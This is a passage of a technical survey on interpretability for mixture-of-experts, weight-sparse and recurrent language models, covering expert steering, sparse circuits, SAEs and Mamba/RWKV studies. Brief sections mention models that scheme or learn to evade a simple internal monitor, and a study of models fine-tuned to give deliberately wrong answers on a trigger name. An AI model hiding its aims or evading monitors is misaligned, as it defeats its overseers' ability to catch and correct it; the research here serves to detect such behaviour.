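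Marbut and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics can locate the experts behind a behaviour. They computed a steering direction from each expert's output and compared each direction's effect with how differently the router used that expert on two kinds of prompt. The two were barely related, with rank correlations from −0.35 to 0.32 across nine combinations of model and system prompt (1 would be perfect agreement). Gpt-oss-20b was the only model in which experts with large routing differences gave better directions than randomly chosen experts.

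One reason may be that Marbut and colleagues counted only the top expert for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, the top expert has just 1.1 times the routing weight of the fourth, so coming first means little. The behaviour is also spread over several parts of the model. The best direction from a single expert had 78% of the effect of ordinary steering on average, but only 54% when the researchers had to use the same layer and token position as ordinary steering.

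### Steering by choosing experts

A researcher can also steer an MoE model by changing the router's scores and leaving the residual stream alone. In SteerMoE, the method that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced, the rules for the score of expert k are

to switch it on: s_k = s_max + ε

to switch it off: s_k = s_min − ε

where s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest scores for the current token and ε is a small number such as 0.01. The router then selects and weights experts as usual. With scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1 and two active experts, switching on the fourth raises its score to 2.01. It replaces the second expert, and it and the first each get a weight of about 0.5. Switching off the first expert instead leaves the second and third, with weights of 0.71 and 0.29.

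To find the right experts, Fayyaz and colleagues compare how often each one runs on two sets of inputs:

Δ = p⁽¹⁾ − p⁽²⁾

The experiment aimed to make models rely on a document they were given rather than on what they learned in training. It used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ran each one with and without the passage that contains the answer. For each expert, Δ is the share of question tokens it runs on with the passage minus the share without it. If an expert runs on 30% of these tokens with the passage and 18% without it, Δ is 0.12. Steering switches on the experts with the highest Δ and switches off those with the lowest.

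The test documents contradicted well-known facts, left out the answer or disagreed with one another. When one document named Google as the developer of the iPod, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards. Steering generally made the models more faithful to the documents, by up to 27 percentage points, and had little effect on an ordinary reading test. The drawback is that a more faithful model will repeat a document's mistakes, as the iPod example shows.

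These gains are consistent with the weak correlations that Marbut and colleagues found, because switching an expert on or off can affect behaviour even if the expert's output is a poor source of steering vectors. But the main comparison is with unmodified models, so it doesn't show whether steering with a vector would have worked as well.

### Borrowing experts from another language

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used gentler changes to the router's scores to improve mathematical performance in languages other than English. They first looked at which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for each language and found that languages share experts most in the middle layers, while the early and late layers have more experts that mainly serve one language.

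Switching off these language-specific experts had different effects at different depths. In the early layers, it reduced accuracy on Swahili mathematics problems from 54.8% to 6.8%, and the model often misread the question. In the late layers, French accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, but the share of answers in French fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. Switching off the middle-layer experts made little difference for most languages.

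Chen and colleagues therefore steered only the middle layers, towards experts associated with English or Chinese:

new score = g + λ · W · |g|

Here g is the original score, W is the share of the expert's use that comes from the chosen language, and λ sets the steering strength. With g = 2, W = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the score rises to 2.4. Experts that already score highly and are strongly associated with the language get the largest increase, so the router can still adapt to each token.

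Steering towards English raised average accuracy over six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering towards Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Each language's score is a multiple of 0.8%, which suggests 125 questions per language, so steering towards English added only about 14 correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili. Chen and colleagues conclude that related languages benefit most, but their evidence that steering towards Chinese helps Japanese is one extra correct answer, and German gained the same.

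### Shortening a model's reasoning

The clearest benefit of choosing experts so far is efficiency. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after they have found it. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) used the SteerMoE rules to reduce this checking.

GPT-5.5 first labeled each segment of a model's reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. A linear probe then predicted the label from Qwen3-30B-A3B's router scores. With scores from nine layers, it reached an average F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.658 for a probe on the best single layer of the residual stream. So even if routing depends mostly on the subject, it also carries a good deal of information about the kind of reasoning step the model is performing.

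Wang and colleagues then looked for experts that run more often during each behaviour and tested which ones to switch on or off. They chose the edits using separate development questions for each combination of four models and four benchmarks. The selected edits reduced the number of generated tokens in all 16 cases, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Editing the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases. In every case, steering saved more tokens than instructing the model to be concise.

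All the selected edits switched off experts associated with planning. On 100 mathematics problems, switching off planning experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B shortened the output by 22%, while switching off reflection experts lengthened it by 5%. This is surprising, since reflection seems the more obvious cause of repeated checking. Wang and colleagues explain that each new round of checking starts with a plan, such as "Let me check again."

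They tested this explanation on another model, Qwen3.6, by picking 314 points that came after its first answer and regenerating the text that followed each one, with and without steering. Without steering, the model's next plan was to try a new angle in 23 cases and to wrap up in another 23. With the planning experts switched off, it wrapped up in 68 cases and tried a new angle in 11.

The model therefore still planned without its "planning experts", but it planned to finish. The label describes when those experts usually run and is a poor guide to what happens without them. Routing statistics were useful for finding candidates, but the researchers still had to test each edit to find out what it did.

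### What a forced route can change

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether forcing tokens onto a route is enough to produce the behaviour that normally goes with it in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They chose one expert per layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B and added a fixed amount to its score. Using the colon routes that Ye and colleagues had found, they forced colons in Python code onto the clock-time route. Digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output, but made up 2% when they forced random experts.

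Forcing a topic was much less effective than forcing a format. Athmaram and colleagues built a route from the experts that Chinese religious words use most and applied it to neutral English prompts. English religious words became seven times as likely as with random experts, but their total probability was still below 1%, and the generated text barely changed. They suggest that formats reinforce themselves, because one digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%, which supports this explanation.

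This result gives two reasons for caution about the RARE findings. First, a router may choose experts based on the subject of a request even if those experts don't determine what the model writes about, perhaps because the residual stream still carries the original topic. Second, the TruthfulQA and CounterFact scores compare the probabilities of given answers, which can change without changing the text the model generates.

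The size of the effect also depends on how much weight the forced expert gets. The added score gave it about 96% of the layer's total weight, compared with 42% for a typical top expert. With the weight set to about 42%, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 12.5%, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

The method is also hard to transfer between MoE models because they weight their experts differently. Qwen3 rescales the weights of its selected experts to add up to 1, but OLMoE does not, and its weights normally add up to about 0.4. The same added score raised OLMoE's total to 0.98, and the clock-time route then produced no more digits than usual. Once the researchers restored the normal total, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%.

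Athmaram and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing one expert that the model had selected by itself. They found no reliable loss specific to the topic or format associated with that expert. The model may have compensated with its other experts, and nobody has yet tested removing a whole route.

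## Language models trained to be sparse

Ordinary MoE models are sparse because sparsity saves computation, and any gain in interpretability is a by-product. Some researchers instead make a model sparse so that it is easier to interpret, even if it then takes more computation to run. If the model's own neurons already represent single concepts, researchers don't need to train an SAE to find those concepts, but they still need ablation, patching and steering to test cause and effect.

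### Zeroing most of the weights

A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI relied on this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where the sparsest models have about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

The models are small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each matrix, by magnitude, are set to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7 and half were kept, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A zeroed weight can return if a later update is large enough. Training starts with a dense model and usually reaches the final sparsity halfway through. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer.

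To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes that can do it. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The algorithm freezes all other nodes at their average activation over the training text, and the remaining circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits with fewer edges (nonzero weights between two nodes) score better.

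Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction quality. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark.

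The team also used a circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by using one attention head to average an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another to check whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model would wrongly close only one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

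Language models trained to be sparse need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and easier to read but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, but the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

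### Are the circuits faithful?

The OpenAI team ran two ablation tests. When they froze everything outside a circuit, the model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so it is also necessary.

A circuit could pass both tests and still misrepresent how the full model works. The search selects circuits for how well they do the task, not how closely they imitate the full model, so it may find a circuit that uses the nodes in a way the full model doesn't. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's computations.

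The OpenAI team acknowledges that its circuits fail a stricter test, causal scrubbing. This test gives an irrelevant node the value it had on some other text, rather than freezing it at its average, and swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Neither change should matter if the explanation is right. The team's circuits pass the swapping test on only some tasks, and early results suggested that passing with random replacements was much harder than with averages.

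The researchers also chose three seemingly simple circuits to explain by hand, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

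*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this dependence on chosen tasks by trying to explain weights one at a time. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, but not for a substantial fraction of the weights in dense models.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

A cheaper approach leaves the weights dense and limits how many activations can be nonzero. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied this limit to the vector that leaves each layer. They kept the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries and set the rest to zero, except in the last two layers. To avoid a sudden change, they phased in the limit over the first fifth of training:

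y = αf(x) + (1 − α) · f(x) · mask

Here f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the mask is 1 for the top 64 entries and 0 for the others, and α falls from 1 to 0. An entry outside the top 64 with a value of 0.5 contributes 0.2 when α is 0.4 and contributes nothing once α reaches 0.

Their main interpretability measure, token entropy, is low if a neuron responds to few of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers, compared with about 8 to 9.5 in much of the dense model. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over roughly 670 tokens, and 9 to about 8,100. So the sparse neurons were more selective, but still responded to many tokens. But setting most activations to zero tends to lower token entropy even if the remaining tokens have nothing in common. A second measure, which accounts for how similar the tokens are, also fell, from about 4.3 to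 between 3.0 and 3.7.

Takahashi and colleagues could steer the model by increasing a single neuron's activation. Increasing a science neuron made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about scientists, but increasing a number neuron produced mostly a jumble of number words. They could also follow a neuron through training. Entry 894 at first responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later did so in nearly all of them. Following a feature this way is harder with SAEs, because those trained on different checkpoints may learn different features.

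The paper's results don't support its conclusion that the limit does not materially harm performance. In the largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.9%, also close to guessing. Scores held up on Winogrande, but the dense model scored only 53.2% there, close to the 50% that guessing between two options would give.

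### The Sparse Transformer's interpretability score

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the feed-forward neurons instead:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 feed-forward neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Only eight can be active at once, so each neuron has to specialise.

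The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts when a neuron is active. The researchers drew 100 neurons at random. For each one, GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated it most and wrote a description. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. If it sorts 17 correctly, the neuron scores 0.85. The score for the model being studied is the average over the 100 neurons, and guessing gives 0.5.

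| Model | Width relative to the residual stream | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 1× | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss | 4× | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 32× | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 32× | 8 | 0.866 |

Widening the dense model from 4× to 32× raised the score by only 0.06, and limiting the number of active neurons added another 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sparsity. The score doesn't require a neuron to have only one meaning, but a description that misses half of what a neuron responds to would usually lose points.

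The sparse model needs eight times as many feed-forward neurons as a dense model with the same loss. It must also calculate the inputs to all 8,192 neurons before choosing the top eight, so it saves little computation on that step. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. They take this to suggest that larger readable models are feasible, though all 35 were tiny.

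Its circuits are small too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Without those 11, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons contribute. Across 15 more prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Small circuits alone don't prove that neurons are readable, since Arora and colleagues found circuits of ordinary dense neurons as small as circuits of SAE features.

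### Testing SAEs against known features

A readable model can also be used to test methods meant for unreadable ones. Every output of a Sparse Transformer layer is a sum of up to eight known vectors from a list of 8,192. An SAE should be able to recover that list, so Korznikov and colleagues trained one with 8,192 features, eight active at a time. They also trained a transcoder of the same size.

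The researchers then matched each true vector to the closest one each method had learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. It has the same form as the layer, which might have given it an advantage, but it still did better when they changed the number of active features or the way it selected them.

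This is worrying for SAEs because their task is harder in a real dense model, where the number of true features is unknown and the features may not add together so simply.

### Experts built to be readable

An MoE layer is already wide and partly sparse, so it is a natural starting point for a readable model. The experts themselves are usually dense, however. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, made two changes in their model, MoE-X. They used ReLU inside each expert, to leave more neurons at zero, and a router that prefers experts likely to have few active neurons. It estimates that number for an expert with D neurons as

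active neurons ≈ D · Φ(μ/σ)

where μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of the neurons' inputs, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. With 2,048 neurons, a ratio μ/σ of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 predicts about 47, so the router would prefer the second expert.

Yang and colleagues trained models on chess games, where the true state of the board is known, and measured how well each model's neurons together recover the board. MoE-X scored 0.840, compared with 0.734 for an ordinary MoE model and 0.608 for a dense one. Almost all of the gain over the ordinary MoE came from ReLU, which raised the score to 0.829 when added alone, while the new router alone raised it to 0.740.

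MoE-X barely beat the ordinary MoE on coverage (0.428 to 0.424). Both scored well above the dense model's 0.356, but they also had about four times as many neurons from which to pick the best. The same selection problem affects Herbst and colleagues' claim that neurons in ordinary MoE models are more monosemantic.

MoE-X lost little capability. On ordinary web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a matching MoE. The larger one scored 14.8, slightly better than its counterpart's 15.4. In a sorting test like the one for the Sparse Transformer, the smaller MoE-X matched SAE features from GPT-2, and the larger one did better.

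*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) introduces MoWE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design in which each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes only to its own entries. In an ordinary MoE layer, every active expert can add to every entry, so their contributions mix. The main MoWE model has 768 experts and a stream of 768 entries, so each expert writes to a different one. The router picks 38 experts per token, and the layer adds nothing to the other 730 entries.

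To score an entry, a language model describes it from 20 passages and rates how well the description fits 20 others. Since a vague description fits almost anything, the researchers also rate a description borrowed from another entry. With r as the first rating and q as the second,

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

The ordinary MoE model had the best raw rating, 0.63, but borrowed descriptions scored 0.50, so its specificity was low. MoWE had 0.60 and 0.16. The researchers repeated the test after rotating the layer's output at random, and trained SAEs on the output of two of the models:

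| Model | Loss | Specificity of its own entries | After random rotation | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary MoE | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | not reported |
| MoWE | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

MoWE's own entries were about as readable as SAE features from the dense model, and applying an SAE to them made them only slightly more readable. MoWE's weaker performance is clearest against the ordinary MoE, whose lower loss corresponds to about 18% lower perplexity, though the MoE had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation. MoWE ran almost as fast as the dense model but had 2.6 times as many parameters.

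Mankash and colleagues attribute the gain to the separate outputs. But those outputs also make the layer's update sparse (about 95% of its entries are zero for any token), and sparsity alone might explain the gain. A dense layer that kept only its 38 largest output entries would be a useful control.

The researchers also used the entries to detect and refuse requests for help with making explosives. A detector that read 15 entries caught 99 of 100 such requests and wrongly flagged eight of 100 harmless ones. For flagged requests, they added stored values to seven entries after the words "I am", and the next token became "not" in all 99 cases. They didn't test the rest of the reply. The same procedure changed nothing in the dense model, but the seven-entry limit puts a dense model at a disadvantage because steering normally uses the whole vector.

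### Do sparse models explain dense ones?

If developers won't deploy readable sparse models, these models are useful mainly for studying dense ones. A dense model may be a compressed version of a larger sparse one, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. If it is, and training tends to find the same algorithms in both, a circuit from a sparse model shows researchers what to look for in a dense one.

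In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) tested the first step. He took the middle feed-forward layer from each of three dense models, the largest with 410 million parameters, and trained smaller dense layers and MoE layers to imitate it. The MoE layers had up to 100,000 experts of one neuron each, plus a small shared expert. In some cases, they imitated the original layer as well as a dense layer with eight times as many active neurons.

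The advantage nearly disappeared when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random ones that had the same mean and covariance, so it depends on other structure in the real activations. For example, suppose the layer must copy its input, and each input is one of 1,000 perpendicular directions. An MoE layer can give each direction its own one-neuron expert and run only one expert at a time, while a dense layer needs at least 1,000 neurons. If inputs can point in any direction, the experts no longer help. Boix-Adsera proves versions of both results.

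This is good evidence that a sparse layer can reproduce what a dense layer does, but the dense layer may not do it in the same way. The imitations had many more neurons in total than the original layers. He didn't test whether people could interpret the experts or whether errors would build up if every layer were replaced.

Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer of 8,192 neurons into a dense one of 1,024. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. Compression can therefore produce the polysemantic neurons seen in dense models, though this doesn't prove that ordinary training produces them the same way.

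The most direct evidence for the second step comes from the "bridges" in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The team trained a sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer dense model. At every layer, an encoder translates dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires that switching from one model to the other partway through preserve the dense model's predictions.

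The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Switching the quotation-mark channel from double to single sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single closing mark. Changing a channel that distinguishes "while True" from "return True" also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

These experiments show that a readable channel in a sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in a dense one. However, the team picked both channels by hand and had trained the sparse model to match this particular dense model. The bracket mistake is better evidence that separately trained models share an algorithm, because the team used the sparse circuit to predict a failure that dense models turned out to have, but other algorithms could also fail on long lists.

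### Is complete understanding worth the cost?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post that gives his personal view, Gao argues for trying to understand models fully. He compares existing tests of behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming (hiding its real aims). He also argues that future systems will differ greatly from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will fail.

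His near-term goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that randomly chosen neurons in the current sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

One commenter on the post replies that complete understanding is unattainable because a capable model contains more detail than a person can hold. Even a seemingly correct answer to a single question could be wrong if an unexamined part of the model changes the result. Models also sometimes compensate for damaged components, which makes partial explanations less reliable. The commenter questions why an explanation should be called complete if the goal is only to make it more reliable. Another commenter defends Gao's approach, arguing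 that models under pressure to satisfy a simple internal monitor may learn to evade it, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

The objection that weight sparsity takes too much computation is harder to answer. Gao himself writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that it comes at "a terrible cost". His team would like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, but at the current ratio, that would take 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model. Limiting activations or changing the experts takes far less computation but leaves the weights dense, so it doesn't produce the short lists of connections that make OpenAI's circuits easy to draw.

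The team's alternative is to build a bridge only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as refusal or deception. This would take much less compute, and a sparse model of refusal could be useful even if the rest of the dense model remained opaque. The sparse model may still be too simple for the purpose. When the OpenAI paper came out, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A first test would be to use a sparse circuit for refusal to predict which unfamiliar harmful requests the dense model will wrongly answer, and then give it those requests.

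## Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV

Every language model discussed so far uses attention to move information between tokens. Recurrent language models replace attention with a fixed-size memory, so findings about attention have no obvious counterpart in them. Since 2024, researchers have tested directly which methods and findings carry over.

### A memory of fixed size

When a transformer reaches the 1,000th token of a text, its attention layers can look back at all 999 earlier tokens, because the model stores a key vector and a value vector for each one. This store grows with the text. A recurrent model keeps only a state h, which is the same size after a million tokens as after ten. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, summarise the update in Mamba, a recurrent model of the type known as a state-space model, as

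hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

where cᵢ depends on the current token and a few before it, F_a sets how much of the old state to keep, and F_b is what the layer adds. Suppose a name sets one entry of the state to 1 and later tokens add nothing to that entry. If F_a is 0.9 at every step, the entry falls to 0.35 after ten tokens. If F_a is 1, the entry stays at 1, and a single step with F_a at 0 erases it. The model can't go back to the earlier token to recover what it erased.

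The few earlier tokens enter cᵢ through a short convolution, which usually mixes the current token's vector with those of the previous three. After updating the state, the layer reads from it, multiplies the result by a gate and adds it to the residual stream. Probes, SAEs and steering vectors can therefore be applied to Mamba's residual stream, which is much like a transformer's, but the state needs new tools.

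Some newer recurrent layers keep a matrix S instead of a vector. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update for one such design, Gated DeltaNet, as

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The part in brackets clears what the matrix held under the key k, the last term then writes the value v under that key, and α makes older content fade. With α and β at 1, writing the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) puts (3, 5) in the first row of S, and a later query of (1, 0) returns it. If the same key appears again with the value (2, 7), the update replaces the row with (2, 7). When keys overlap, their values mix, much like features in superposition. RWKV, another recurrent family, had a vector state in version 4 and has had a matrix state since version 5. RWKV and SpikingBrain both use forms of linear attention.

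### EleutherAI's 2024 study

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. To test the first, contrastive steering, they fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on chat data and compared them with two transformers of similar size, BTLM-3B and Llama-2-7B-chat. They used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The steering vector was the usual difference between two average activations, taken at the answer letter.

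The steering method worked without architectural changes, but its effects were moderate. At the best layer, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and sycophancy barely changed in either. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama-2 on some behaviours but more consistently, since stronger steering did not always produce a larger effect in Llama-2.

Paulo and colleagues expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, so they also computed the same difference for the state and added it there. Since the state carries forward, they could add the vector once, just before the reply, instead of at every token. They asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", and it wrote the story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly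 better than steering either alone, but the effects weren't additive, probably because steering the stream already changes the state.

The second method, the tuned lens, shows which token a model would predict next if it stopped at a middle layer. It applies a trained linear map to the residual stream at that layer, then applies the model's own output matrix. In both recurrent families, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's early layers, the lens returned the input token because these Mamba models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the output. Transformers can share this matrix too, so recurrence does not explain the difference.

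The third test is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard Bob questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

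Across probing methods and tasks, the average score was 0.71 for Mamba and 0.67 for BTLM. Both models averaged 0.92 on sentiment and about 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks, so success depended far more on the task than on the architecture. The paper's summary shows a much larger gap for one method, 0.76 for Mamba against 0.52 for BTLM, but BTLM's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71. A separate detector for flagging Bob prompts as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

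Probing transferred to recurrent models, and so did the finding that a model's activations can reveal a correct answer when its output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues did not study circuits.

### Do Mamba and a transformer learn the same features?

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, with Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12. Both models were trained on the same text collection and use the same tokenizer. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of each model and recorded the features' activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

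The best of 590,000 candidates may correlate fairly well by chance, and two SAEs trained on the same model never agree perfectly. The researchers therefore ran three comparisons to put the Mamba score in context:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.725 |
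| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below about 0.2 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowered the correlation between matching features from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the transformer as well lowered it to 0.73, and switching to Mamba lowered it only slightly further, to 0.69. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia usually had its match around layer 12 of Mamba. Neurons matched much less well, with an average correlation of 0.29. Wang and colleagues also reported in the 2024 preprint that a repeat with RWKV supported their conclusions.

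The drop in similarity from switching architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.04, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia and so had twice as many candidate features to match. A bigger limitation is that the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, such as a suffix or punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Such a score can mean that the features differ, or that they represent the same concept but respond most strongly to different examples, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. A feature for something like deception would probably fall in the same ambiguous range.

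Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a small Pythia model. They measured alignment by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, but they chose that threshold after seeing the scores, the highest of which was only 0.41. They also didn't compare the scores with a random baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38, so the 99.98% figure is weak evidence of similarity.

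### The induction circuit and where it stores information

If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a language model will often predict "Potter". Researchers call this induction. In transformers, one attention head records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", another head uses this record to find "Potter" and copy it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba by patching activations along selected paths. The state in layer 17 mattered most. The convolution in that layer combined the two tokens and wrote the result into the state, and the model later retrieved it from there. The algorithm is therefore much the same, except that the convolution and the state replace the two heads.

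However, Mamba stores the link between tokens one position later than a transformer does. In "Harry Potter was", the transformer records the link between "Harry" and "Potter" at "Potter", while Mamba writes it into its state at "was". The researchers call this the off-by-one pattern and don't know why it arises. Someone who patched Mamba only at the transformer's storage position could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

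Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, came close to this conclusion at first. They trained small two-layer models on lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right next token is 3. They replaced the first C with another token, so the model no longer predicted 3, and then restored the original activation at one position before the second layer. In the largest transformer, restoring it at the 3 raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 100%. In the largest Mamba, this had almost no effect, but restoring it at the final C raised the probability from 5% to 90%. Mamba's first layer had apparently both linked C to 3 and retrieved the 3, with no intermediate step.

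Patching inside the layer did reveal an intermediate step. The convolution carried information about the key forward, usually to the token after the value, the same off-by-one pattern as before. Without the convolution, Mamba couldn't learn the task. On a second task, where keys and values need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the circuit.

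The off-by-one pattern isn't universal either. In the models that *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied, the convolution left values in place and shifted keys forward by one position, so each key lined up with its value at the value's token.

### Steering recurrent and hybrid models

Many recent models are hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested which part of a hybrid carries a task learned from examples in the prompt. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and averaged each head's output at the last token to get the head's function vector. They then added the vectors of the most influential heads to prompts without examples, to see whether the models could still do the task.

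Steering with function vectors worked in transformers and in Mamba. In the two hybrids, Zamba2 and Hymba, nearly all the benefit came from the attention heads. Zamba2 has 192 attention heads and 2,368 recurrent ones, and steering the recurrent heads worsened its performance on tasks that required understanding a passage. Steering had little effect on Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, although the model can learn from examples. Wang, Tse and Zhu suspect it does so through a different mechanism. Zamba2's recurrent layers are also of the Mamba-2 type, which may be why steering them didn't help. Hymba uses the original Mamba, but the study treated each of its recurrent layers as a single head, which is too coarse to rule out function vectors in part of a layer.

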